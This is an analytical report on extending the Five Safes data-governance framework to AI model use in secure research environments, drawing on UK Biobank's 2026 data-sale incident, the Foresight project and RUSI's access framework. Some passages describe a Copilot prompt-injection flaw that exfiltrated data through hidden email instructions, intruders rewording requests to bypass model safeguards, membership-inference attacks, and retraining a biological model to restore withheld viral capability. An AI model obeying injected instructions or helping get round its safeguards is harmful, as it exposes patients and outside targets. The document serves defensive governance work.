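*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie, 2025) describes the framework as a theory that divides disclosure risk into five parts. Disclosure risk is the chance that someone learns confidential information about a person or firm from the data. Custodians also define their own rules in terms of this risk. UK LLC, for example, allows AI methods that are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and "considered safe from a disclosure risk perspective". Of these conditions, only ethical approval could cover harm to people outside the data.

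Work on AI in secure data environments has mostly kept this focus, because a model can retain details of the records it was trained on. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warned that an output checker cannot conclude that a model is safe just because they see nothing disclosive in it. UK LLC bans researchers from taking any AI model out because its weights might contain participants' data. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how serious the resulting leak would be. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson) also assesses the risk of releasing models trained on secure data.

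These proposals deal with models that researchers train on the data and want to take out of the secure environment. The hospital team wants to use a model that somebody else trained, and the danger is what that model can already do.

Green and Ritchie limit their account of the Five Safes to research uses such as statistical analysis, because they think AI modelling presents different challenges. They also cite a 2022 review by Jefferson and colleagues, which concluded that AI models fit the existing framework, with new ethical problems covered under "safe projects", training under "safe people" and technical controls under "safe outputs". However, that review addressed how to prevent trained models from disclosing data, so it does not show whether the framework can govern misuse.

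### Locking up hazardous data

One proposal does use the Five Safes to protect people other than those the data describe. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI models for biology, which learn from material such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. A model trained on the wrong data might help somebody design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, so the paper proposes controlling the most hazardous data before developers can train on it.

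Some evidence suggests that withholding data from training can weaken a model's dangerous capabilities. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about such viruses improved. Anyone who obtains the withheld data may therefore be able to restore the capability.

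The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model how variants of pandemic-capable viruses become more dangerous than the natural forms. Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it. Level 1 requires access logs and limits on how fast users can download data, and level 2 requires accredited users. From level 3, users also need approval for their particular use, and the data should be kept in a secure data environment.

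Bloomfield and colleagues organise the rules for these environments under the Five Safes. Much of this is familiar, including isolated machines, approved users and checks on outputs. Their additions are aimed at misuse:

- Environments classify data by biological hazard as well as by how easily they identify a person.
- Access agreements prohibit malicious or unduly dangerous aims, and users may need biosecurity training.
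- Researchers cannot export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.
- Output checkers also look for dangerous genetic sequences, laboratory protocols and advice on improving them.

The tiers rest on the assumption that data on what a virus does, such as how well it spreads, will matter more than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to hold but want others to test it. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences only, and if that approach works widely, the tiers will need revising. Existing secure data environments are also unproven for very large training runs.

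The plan covers newly created data and model training, so it would not govern a hospital team's daily use of a finished model. A general-purpose frontier model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and a custodian cannot remove what it learned. The plan is still a useful precedent because it shows that custodians could keep the five headings and ask a different question under each.

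### Controlling access to the model

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published a framework that starts from the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers outside evaluators who test closed models for dangerous capabilities. These evaluators often need more access than ordinary customers, and developers worry about the risks of granting it. The framework is based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

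Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough about its construction to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get past its safeguards. Staff might expose sensitive information by accident. Somebody might steal an evaluator's login details, or keep using access that should have ended. In the framework, "weaponisation", meaning the use of the model to cause real harm, is a possible outcome of these failures.

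It also distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send prompts and read answers but know little about how the model works. At the middle level, they have partial access to its internals and may be able to train it further. At the highest level, they have full access, including to the weights. The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. The table gives some of the ratings.

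| Type of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Weaponisation | Stolen login details | Access kept too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

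Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative. They left out open-weight models. Applied to the hospital by analogy, the matrix would separate researchers who can only type prompts from administrators who can alter a local model's weights, two groups that the Five Safes might treat alike. The researchers have one of the least risky forms of access overall, though it is enough for attempts to get past the safeguards. The administrators could remove the safeguards for everyone.

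Many of the framework's controls would be familiar to a custodian, although it never mentions the Five Safes. They include security screening for staff, access limited to one evaluation, and environments that prevent exports. Hurel and colleagues cite a case that shows why preventing exports matters. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had relied on safe people without a safe setting, much as custodians did when they sent out copies of patient records.

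The framework gives more attention to what happens after approval than the Five Safes do. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen login details and access kept too long make the other risks worse, whatever the type of access. They recommend hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual behaviour and login details that expire automatically. A secure data environment could adopt all three without changing its approach to data.

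But many of the controls protect the developer's property. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing evaluators' sessions and query patterns to stop anyone stealing or copying the model. To guard against weaponisation, they recommend vetting, clearance-based access, and a duty to report dangerous capabilities to the developer. These measures make sense for a small number of professional evaluators, but in a hospital somebody would also have to notice when a researcher used the model to harm an outsider.

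### The five questions applied to a model

*Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, separates managerial controls (projects, people and settings) from statistical controls (data and outputs). The managerial controls carry over to a model fairly well, but the statistical ones need to be replaced almost entirely because they measure how easily someone could identify a person or firm.

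The table shows what each heading would have to cover. "Inference" marks a step that neither proposal takes.

| Heading | What it controls now | What it would have to control for a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Lawful and ethical use of the data | What the team may use the model for, with dangerous aims prohibited | Bloomfield and colleagues, for pathogen data; inference for everyday use |
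| People | Users' competence and honesty with data | Users' trustworthiness with a dangerous tool, and proof of who is at the keyboard | Bloomfield and colleagues; Hurel and colleagues |
| Settings | Ways of taking data out | Ways of copying the weights, and the networks and tools the model can reach | Bloomfield and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues for weights; inference for tools |
| Data | Detail that could identify somebody | Hazardous training data, and how capable a model the team receives | Bloomfield and colleagues for training data; inference for capability |
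| Outputs | Personal information in results | Harmful instructions, code and biological designs | Bloomfield and colleagues for biology; inference for the rest |

**Projects.** Under this heading, Ritchie and Tava ask in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* whether a project has a public benefit "or excessive risk". That is broad enough to include risk to outsiders. But approval restrains a user of data partly because the dataset limits what anyone can do with it. A researcher cannot use discharge letters to study tax evasion, for example. A general-purpose model that the custodian approves for reading those letters can also write malicious code, and the approval panel can judge the intended use only from the applicant's description.

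**People.** ONS accreditation tests whether researchers have enough statistical training and know the confidentiality rules. It was not designed to test whether they would use a model honestly, though honest people probably would. AI agents are harder to classify because they choose some of their own steps. Green and Ritchie describe a debate over whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs. An agent cannot sign a declaration or be deterred by career penalties, so it may be more useful to treat it as part of the setting and restrict what it can access.

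**Settings.** An isolated machine can prevent a local model from attacking outside systems, even if its user wants it to. The AI Security Institute's agents could act against real targets partly because they had internet access. But isolation cannot stop a person from reading the model's answers. *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) points out that a remote user can record the screen, and that even in a locked room a user can take out whatever they can remember. Someone who memorises patient records can take out only a few people's details, but someone misusing a model may need only a short set of harmful instructions.

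**Data.** Custodians give researchers no more detail than a project requires. The equivalent for models would be to supply the least capable one that can do the job. This would help if a small model could read the letters accurately enough. But a model's skills are harder to separate than columns in a table, where a custodian can delete one without affecting the others. The skill a model uses to write analysis code also helps it write malware. The results from withholding viral data from training come from ESM3 and Evo 2, which are specialised biological models, and may not apply to a general-purpose one.

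**Outputs.** An output checker looks for things such as a small count in a table or an outlier on a chart. Instructions for breaking into a network contain neither and name no patient, so a checker could follow the rules and still release them. Output checking also misses anything a researcher reads on the screen and never asks to export. Bloomfield and colleagues would add biosecurity screening, but a statistician would need specialist help to do it. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, which applies to a secure data environment in Dundee, asks researchers to discuss AI projects with HIC staff at the start. This discussion is meant to prevent disclosure, but it would also be a good time to ask which model a team wants and what it expects to export.

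### An honest team and a stolen login

Suppose the hospital adopts these additions and runs an open-weight model inside its secure data environment. The team applies to use the model to find discharge letters that lack a plan for following up abnormal test results. The panel approves only that use. It also asks whether a smaller model would be accurate enough, and the team tests two on a sample before choosing. The researchers log in with hardware keys, and the model has no internet access and only the tools the project needs.

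The team finishes with a table of results and some analysis code, and an output checker looks for small groups of patients before releasing both. The new controls add a little time to this team's application and have almost no effect afterwards. The main risk is that the screening for harmful content will flag letters about overdoses. The hospital can reduce that risk by screening only what researchers ask to export, since a table of follow-up rates is unlikely to mention poisons. However, it would then miss harmful answers that researchers read on screen but don't export.

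Isolation also protects an honest team from instructions hidden in its data. Hurel and colleagues describe a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in 2025, that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send out private data. A letter copied from an outside source could in theory contain such instructions. A model with no outside connection might give a wrong answer, but it could not send patients' records to an attacker.

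Suppose an intruder gets into a researcher's account and asks the model for code to attack the supplier's network. The project is approved and the account belongs to an accredited researcher, so the checks on projects and people do not stop the request. Removing names from the letters does not protect the supplier. The model may refuse, but the intruder can reword the request or try to get past its safeguards.

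If the intruder gets the code and submits it for export among the team's analysis scripts, a checker looking for patient information may well approve it. An intruder working from home could also photograph the screen.

The remaining safeguard is the setting. A hardware key would make the break-in much harder, and requiring researchers to work in a supervised room would make it harder still. Isolation would keep the code from being run against the supplier from inside the hospital. If the accredited researcher is the one misusing the model, the hardware key would not help, and the hospital depends on someone reading the logs with this kind of misuse in mind.

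### Critics and defenders of the framework

Culnane and colleagues argued that the Five Safes was unfit for governing data, and Green and Ritchie defended the framework three years later. Several of their disagreements are more serious for a model than for data, while others matter less.

Culnane and colleagues first object to the word "safe", arguing that no person or dataset is ever completely safe and that the label encourages false confidence. Green and Ritchie call this a "straw man" because the headings are scales, and their reply applies equally to a model. They concede that organisations misuse the framework, and mention a UK government body that declared itself "Five Safes compliant", a claim they consider meaningless.

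A more substantial dispute is whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Supporters have compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which an engineer raises one control and lowers another. Culnane and colleagues compare it to a house of cards. A dishonest user can describe a project falsely, get round the limits of a remote setting and disguise an output, so wrongly trusting a user can make the other safeguards fail.

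Green and Ritchie agree that the parts depend on each other. How far a custodian can trust users depends on the computer system, and how well the system works depends on the users' training. They therefore reject any formula of the kind *safe use = f(people, setting)*, in which an assessor scores each part separately. They would instead write *f(people | setting, setting | people)*, where the bar means "given", and they want custodians to judge the whole arrangement together.

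For data, this is a good answer, because at least one control still works against a dishonest user. If the custodian has removed enough detail, the user cannot recover it. In the case of the stolen login, neither the reduced detail in the letters nor a conventional output check protected the supplier, so protection depended entirely on the controls on people and settings. The house of cards therefore describes the framework better when the danger is misuse of a model, unless the custodian finds effective replacements for the two statistical controls.

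Assessing risk only once is also a bigger problem for a model than for data. Culnane and colleagues criticise the framework for encouraging custodians to do this at the start, which they compare to preparing a cyclist with a helmet, lights and training while ignoring the traffic. For data, the outside risk comes from other datasets that somebody could link to the records, and it changes as organisations publish more. For a model, the outside risk includes every newly discovered way of getting past the safeguards. An acceptable model may therefore become unsafe within days, even if nobody at the hospital has changed anything.

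Green and Ritchie discuss the Australian Computer Society's proposal to add headings such as "safe lifecycle" and "safe response". They think custodians can address these matters under the existing five headings, for instance by including a plan for breaches when they design the system. That is reasonable, but the Five Safes include no rule for when a custodian should repeat the assessment.

The dispute over judgement and measurement is less one-sided. Culnane and colleagues want custodians to prefer methods with mathematical guarantees, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. Green and Ritchie reply that most of the risks have no meaningful measure. Even a precise estimate of disclosure risk depends on guesses about who might attack, why, and with what other information. Culnane and colleagues' criticism is somewhat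 weaker when applied to a model, because custodians have no equivalent of differential privacy to limit what a user can do with a harmful answer.

But custodians' decades of experience are with disclosure, and few of their staff have the expertise in cyberattacks or biological weapons to judge misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for asking non-experts to apply vague standards, such as whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Yet their own draft tiers also use "reasonably anticipated", and they leave the Board to turn the tiers into clear definitions, which suggests that such rules are difficult to write even for specialists.

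Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework leaves organisations to regulate themselves. A custodian has strong reasons to prevent leaks of patient records, because it faces legal penalties and may lose the public's trust. It has less to lose if a researcher uses its model to attack a stranger, particularly if nobody can trace the attack back to the custodian. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that neither scientists nor their funders should have the final say on hazardous data. The same reasoning would favour outside oversight of powerful models in secure data environments.

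The criticism that the Five Safes framework is detached from privacy law matters less for misuse of a model, because privacy law does little for the victim of a cyberattack whose data the hospital never held.

Some custodians may prefer to add a sixth heading for the model. The Australian Computer Society's list also includes "safe outcomes", about the final uses of a project's results, and "safe use", about their moral and practical effects. Green and Ritchie doubt that more headings help, because the headings overlap and it becomes unclear what each one covers, though they accept that autonomous systems might one day need their own heading. In *the success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation called the framework "a huge success story" and recommended a review of it.

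Adding a sixth heading to the Five Safes would at least make a custodian ask whom the model could harm beyond the people in the data. It would do little else unless the custodian also changed the existing five, because preventing misuse would still depend on the approval panel, the login system, the isolated machines and the output checkers.

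## What experience with secure data environments shows

Custodians have protected records for years with approval panels, login systems and output checkers, and their experience shows how these controls perform when the number of users grows and when somebody breaks the rules. OpenSAFELY, a British platform, checks every result before it leaves the platform. UK Biobank, which has far more users, did not check every result, and in April 2026 its data appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

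### Checking every result

The Bennett Institute at Oxford, which Goldacre directs, built OpenSAFELY with the NHS to analyse patients' electronic records. Researchers write code that runs on the records, and they get back tables and graphs without opening the raw data. Experienced data scientists check the results before release, according to the institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

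By December 2024, analysts from 32 organisations were running 181 projects on the OpenSAFELY platform and had published 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). NHS England reviews every project. OpenSAFELY's *Projects* gives a public summary of each study by the first wave of users and an email address for the people running it.

The checkers' workload grew quickly, from fewer than 10 requests a month in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). The count is only a rough guide to the work, because a request may contain one table or a full report with many results. To limit the work and the risk, the platform asks researchers to request no more than they need.

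Checkers also need training, and most used to learn on the job. In 2019, ONS commissioned a course from a team led by Felix Ritchie, who co-wrote the defence of the Five Safes discussed earlier. It covers the risks of different kinds of output and what to do when a researcher objects to a rejection. More than 40 OpenSAFELY researchers had taken a version of it by May 2023, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023).

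These figures show that a platform of this size can check results carefully by hand and still support productive research. They don't include the number of risky results the checkers missed, which is harder to measure because a missed result causes no visible problem unless someone exploits it.

The table sets OpenSAFELY beside the ONS service described earlier and UK Biobank's platform as it was before the data appeared for sale.

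| Environment | Scale | How researchers use the records | Check before results leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS Secure Research Service | 868 active projects, July 2026 | In a safe room or by monitored remote access | Two members of staff checked each output, in the practice described in 2017 |
| OpenSAFELY | 181 projects, December 2024 | Through code, without seeing raw records | Trained checkers review results by hand |
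| UK Biobank, before the closure | About 28,600 researchers notified when it closed | Directly, on a cloud platform | None |

### Copies that UK Biobank could not recall

UK Biobank holds health data, including genome sequences, on 500,000 volunteers. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download de-identified data under a contract. They had to keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it when their project ended, usually after three years. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

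UK Biobank's June Oversight Committee report (2026) shows how hard it is to recover downloaded data. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. Around 700 had not confirmed deleting it, although their contracts had expired and UK Biobank had sent reminders. Some may have deleted the files without confirming it, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. About 1,200 other projects could lawfully keep their copies for up to a year longer.

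Researchers also published data by accident. Journals commonly require researchers to post their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data with their code to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025, according to The Next Web. Anyone can copy a public file before a notice takes effect.

UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from its data without the participant's help. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who identified a neighbour would have little reason to report it.

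In 2024, UK Biobank stopped most downloads and required researchers to work on its cloud platform, which it had introduced for genome data too large to send out. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered this the most important protection, because the old system had depended on trust. But UK Biobank believes the data offered for sale in 2026 came from the cloud platform.

### How the data reached a shopping site

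On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants.

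In two of the three cases, the hospital said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The third case remains unclear. A screenshot in the listing contained identifiers UK Biobank had issued to a project at one Beijing hospital, but a dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project in Shanghai. UK Biobank acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little chance to verify them.

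UK Biobank had marked its own data files on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed to publish their results. Nobody checked whether those files contained results. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data files and then exported them as if they were research findings.

medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had identified the weakness in March, a month before the listings came to light. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, wrote that UK Biobank seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed whether it met the Five Safes. UK Biobank did say that it followed the framework. Under "safe outputs", however, it meant that its staff reviewed researchers' publications, by which time any stolen file would be long gone.

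UK Biobank's monitoring did not detect the listings, although UK Biobank paid an outside company to search the internet and the dark web for its data. The company that ran its platform reported unusual downloads after they happened. An independent risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale.

Once UK Biobank had samples, though, it could trace them to particular projects by comparing them with its internal records. It banned the hospitals it considered responsible, and Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although its contractor obtained a sample from one of the three sellers.

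The breach also disrupted the work of users who had followed the rules. On April 23, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and stopped analyses that were already running. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May. It instead planned a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, and extended every project by six months, according to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*. Meanwhile, researchers complained that they had missed thesis deadlines and might miss funding milestones.

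The reopening was still under way in November. That month, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would vet researchers and institutions more closely, look more actively for violations and strengthen its penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a meeting on December 16 to tell its researchers what they may now take off the platform.

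Few volunteers left the study. By May 22, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals among the about 425,000 people it could contact, roughly one in 2,700. Another 109 had asked about withdrawing but had not yet decided. Those who heard the news from the media before UK Biobank wrote to them were the most upset, which suggests that a custodian should be ready to contact everyone affected on the day an incident becomes public.

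### Why a trained model is harder to check than a table

A checker can see that a table cell describes only one patient and ask the researcher to merge it with another cell, but nobody can find the records a model has retained by reading its weights. UK Biobank's committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that users could prompt models trained on its participants' data to reproduce it, and called for a faster review of the risk.

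An attacker may be able to learn something sensitive about a patient without extracting a record. Models often make more confident predictions on examples from their training data, so someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may be able to test whether the patient's data was used in training. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, confirming that a patient was included would reveal a diagnosis.

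GRAIMATTER, a project led by Emily Jefferson at the University of Dundee and funded by DARE UK, published recommendations on releasing such models in 2022. It advised researchers and environment staff to plan for release from the start of a project and to run simulated attacks on a finished model before releasing it. The team also developed software to run these attacks. A checker could then judge the model by how much an attacker learns from it, without interpreting the weights.

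A simulated attack can reveal a leak, but passing the test does not prove that a model is safe, because someone may later devise a better attack. If that happens, the custodian cannot recall the model, just as UK Biobank could not recall its downloaded files.

The Swansea framework offers an alternative to releasing models. Hotchkiss and colleagues developed it through workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public, and put it into use in Dementias Platform UK's data portal. Besides assessing the risk of releasing a model, they built a way to host models inside the environment, so that other researchers can test or further train them there. They also set up federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

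Hotchkiss and colleagues found that early users thought the framework balanced innovation and privacy well. This is useful evidence that researchers and data owners can agree on a procedure, but it doesn't replace testing whether someone can extract data from models approved under the framework.

medConfidential would go further and keep large models in. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it argues that researchers can do all the abstract safety testing inside the environment and then export what they learned. Its example is RECOVERY, the British trial that showed which Covid patients benefited from the steroid dexamethasone. Doctors could act on that finding, and other scientists could challenge it, without access to any patient's record.

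Secure data environments suit research that produces findings, but they are less well suited to prediction tools, because a hospital that wants a forecast for a new patient has to run the model on that patient's record. Someone would have to bring the record into the environment or release the model from it. NHS England faced a version of this problem with a model called Foresight, but the project stopped for a different reason.

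### Foresight

In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training an AI model called Foresight on de-identified NHS data from 57 million people in England. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* explains that Foresight learns to predict what happens next to a patient from earlier medical events, much as a language model predicts the next word.

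All the training took place inside NHS England's secure data environment. The project's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, describes a dataset of 13 billion events, such as diagnoses, operations and prescriptions, from 51 million patients. To process it, the team installed the environment's first multi-GPU cluster, with support from Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks. The project is a precedent for serious AI work in a sealed environment, although a frontier model needs far more computing power.

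Family doctors had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19, and Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* reported that the pilot was limited to that purpose. Richard Dobson, who co-led the work, called the data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) and wanted eventually to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

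Within a month, family doctors' leaders objected. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that the Covid data would train an AI model. It wanted the project paused during an investigation, and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator (RCGP, 2025). NHS England then paused the project, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported.

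The doctors objected to the purpose of the work and did not allege a leak. Locked-down machines and output checks could not have settled whether training a general prediction model counted as Covid research. That decision belonged to whoever approved the project, and the parties still disagree about who that was.

medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives the fullest account of what happened next, from a strongly critical position. It says Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute whose data science centre gave the team access, told the regulator that it made no decisions about the data and that NHS England made them all. The regulator accepted that NHS England was responsible, and the basis of the doctors' complaint against HDR UK fell away.

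In August 2026, current and former HDR UK researchers published a preprint on Foresight. medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts HDR UK's earlier account, because it credits one of the institute's leaders with coordinating approvals and lists the institute as the contact for data requests. Neither point proves this, because an organisation can coordinate approvals and answer enquiries without making the decisions. But if outsiders have to infer from a contact address who approved the use of a nation's medical records, the record of approvals was inadequate.

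medConfidential's comparison with other projects is more telling. After the dispute, eight other projects using the same Covid data went to NHS England's independent advisory group, and most had to improve their applications before they satisfied it. The Foresight team never applied, according to medConfidential, so nobody knows whether the group would have approved the project.

According to the preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to evaluate the predictions. When NHS England paused their access, they had not yet asked to export any of those results through output checking. medConfidential therefore questions the basis for the optimistic statements of May 2025.

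In a case study quoted by medConfidential, NHS England said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". That claim may rest partly on an earlier study led by King's College London, which according to Digital Health found in 2024 that Foresight could accurately forecast a range of medical events from NHS records. The finding would justify optimism about the method, but not NHS England's claim, because nobody outside the environment had seen the national model's results.

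In July 2026, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused, and medConfidential reported the same after the preprint appeared. The pause kept the model and its results inside the environment while the dispute continued. If the team had trained the model on downloaded copies of the data, NHS England would have had to rely on the researchers to stop.

### What carries over to access to AI models

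Accreditation is worth copying, but UK Biobank's experience shows how it fails. In the two cases where the hospitals explained what happened, UK Biobank had vetted the registered researchers, but other people then used their accounts. A hospital that offers a powerful model to its researchers would face the same problem. A supervised room would work better than hardware keys, which would not solve the problem because a researcher who wants to help a colleague can lend a key as easily as a password.

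Public registers could also be used for frontier models. They let people outside the approval process object, as the family doctors did once they learned about Foresight. A hospital could publish which model each project uses and for what purpose without revealing any prompts. For authorised security testing, the register would have to be vaguer, since a company may not want to disclose which of its systems are about to be tested.

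A register can describe only what the custodian knows. medConfidential alleges that the HDR UK centre had no internal barriers between Covid projects, so that every project could access any dataset in the environment and nobody could be sure which datasets Foresight had used. If a hospital gives every project the same general-purpose model with the same tools, its register will be just as uninformative about what each team could do.

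Sanctions worked best where the custodian still controlled access. UK Biobank could shut the banned hospitals out of its platform at once, but it was still pursuing hundreds of institutions that held old copies. Similarly, a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to copies that users have already downloaded.

Tracing misuse would be harder with a model. UK Biobank could link a screenshot to a project because it contained identifiers issued to that project. Malicious code carries no such marker, so investigators would need logs that connect it to a user. UK Biobank obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 but warned that they might be incomplete. Logs with similar gaps could omit the session that produced the code.

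Independent checking may be the most valuable practice to carry over to frontier AI, because UK Biobank's own description of its controls gave a misleading impression of their safety. A single attempt to export a disguised data file would have exposed the gap in those controls. UK Biobank now expects its platform to be ready for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment by the end of 2027. The government has also published guidance on protecting genomic data that uses the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Guidance will help only if someone outside the organisation tests whether the controls exist.

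Other features of secure data environments, such as human review of each output, depend on conditions that AI services do not share. OpenSAFELY's checkers handled about 40 requests a month. The hospital team's job alone would generate 40,000 prompts and as many answers. If a reviewer spent one minute on each letter and its answer, the review would take about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work. Researchers can wait days for a table, but a model that needed human approval for each answer would be useless for this task.

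The staff needed to check outputs depends on the number of users as well as the number of prompts. UK Biobank estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 360 researchers it notified of the closure. That is a large expense for a charity, even though its users were researchers with approved projects, who export results only occasionally. A public AI service would have many more users, most of them unvetted.

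Secure data environments also usually have one custodian who can stop everything, as UK Biobank and NHS England have done. With a hosted model, the hospital, the provider and sometimes a cloud company can each stop the work, but none is clearly responsible for investigating. Foresight ran inside a single environment, and there was still a dispute about who had approved it. A hospital and a provider should therefore agree in writing who decides what before the first letter is sent.

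### Whether software can do more of the checking

Defenders of output checking can reply that slow human review is a temporary limitation. A computer could apply many of the checkers' rules, such as refusing any table with a very small count. The Bennett Institute and the developers of Cantabular, a program for producing statistical tables, tested this idea in 2021. The Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021) describes a prototype that looked for three problems in tables: results that identify a person, results that reveal something new about a person, and tables with too many nearly empty cells. The test showed that OpenSAFELY and Cantabular could work together, but it left further questions open and did not measure how much staff time the combined system would save.

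SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) continued this work with funding from DARE UK. Its developers produced open-source software that checks common statistical results against disclosure rules and presents the findings to a human checker. The software has some support for AI models, building on GRAIMATTER's simulated attacks. It is meant to assist staff, who still decide what to release. This should let them spend less time on routine tables and more on difficult cases, each of which still needs human review.

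To automate more of the decision, UK Biobank is buying an "airlock" that holds every file a researcher wants to export and an AI-based "decision engine" that inspects the file and reduces the need for human review. UK Biobank argues that software would be more consistent than a large team of people. But the software will also have to handle users who deliberately disguise data, as the sellers apparently did, and a consistent mistake is easier to exploit once someone discovers it.

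The schedule has slipped. In April, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, expected the system around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The summary of the committee's report gave early 2027, but the detailed timetable showed the decision engine being finished between April and June that year. Until then, UK Biobank planned to check results by hand, with limited capacity.

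Even if such a system worked, detecting misuse of a model would be harder. A file of participants' records has recognisable features, such as one row per person, and UK Biobank can compare it with the original data. Someone checking a model's answers for misuse has no original to compare them with. Software could sort through the hospital's 40,000 answers, which people cannot do, but somebody would first have to specify what it should look for.

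## How well misuse can be detected when provider staff cannot read the content

To detect misuse, a provider uses software to check each request as it arrives, link one customer's requests over days or weeks, and link accounts that belong to different customers. People then investigate what the software finds. Hiding the text from the provider's staff weakens some of this work far more than the rest.

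The table shows who can still do each part, assuming that the custodian of a local model keeps logs and that the enclave runs the provider's classifier and erases each request afterwards.

| | Local deployment | Hosted, ZDR only | Hosted, customer-held records | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one request | Custodian's classifiers | Provider's software | Provider's software | Provider's software, inside the enclave |
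| Linking requests over time | Custodian | Provider, from usage data only | Provider's software, while the records last | Nobody, without a separate record |
| Linking accounts across customers | Nobody | Provider, from account and usage data | Provider, from account and usage data; neither company has confirmed that it compares text | Provider, from account data; nobody if users are anonymous |
| Human investigation | Custodian's staff | Customer's staff, if they keep their own logs | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, if they keep their own logs |

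### Judging a single request

Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers can still check requests to a hosted model without a person seeing the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists several kinds, including content filters, language models that follow written instructions, and probes that read signals inside the hosted model.

Most published error rates come from the developers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested their classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Claude's refusal rate in ordinary conversations also rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

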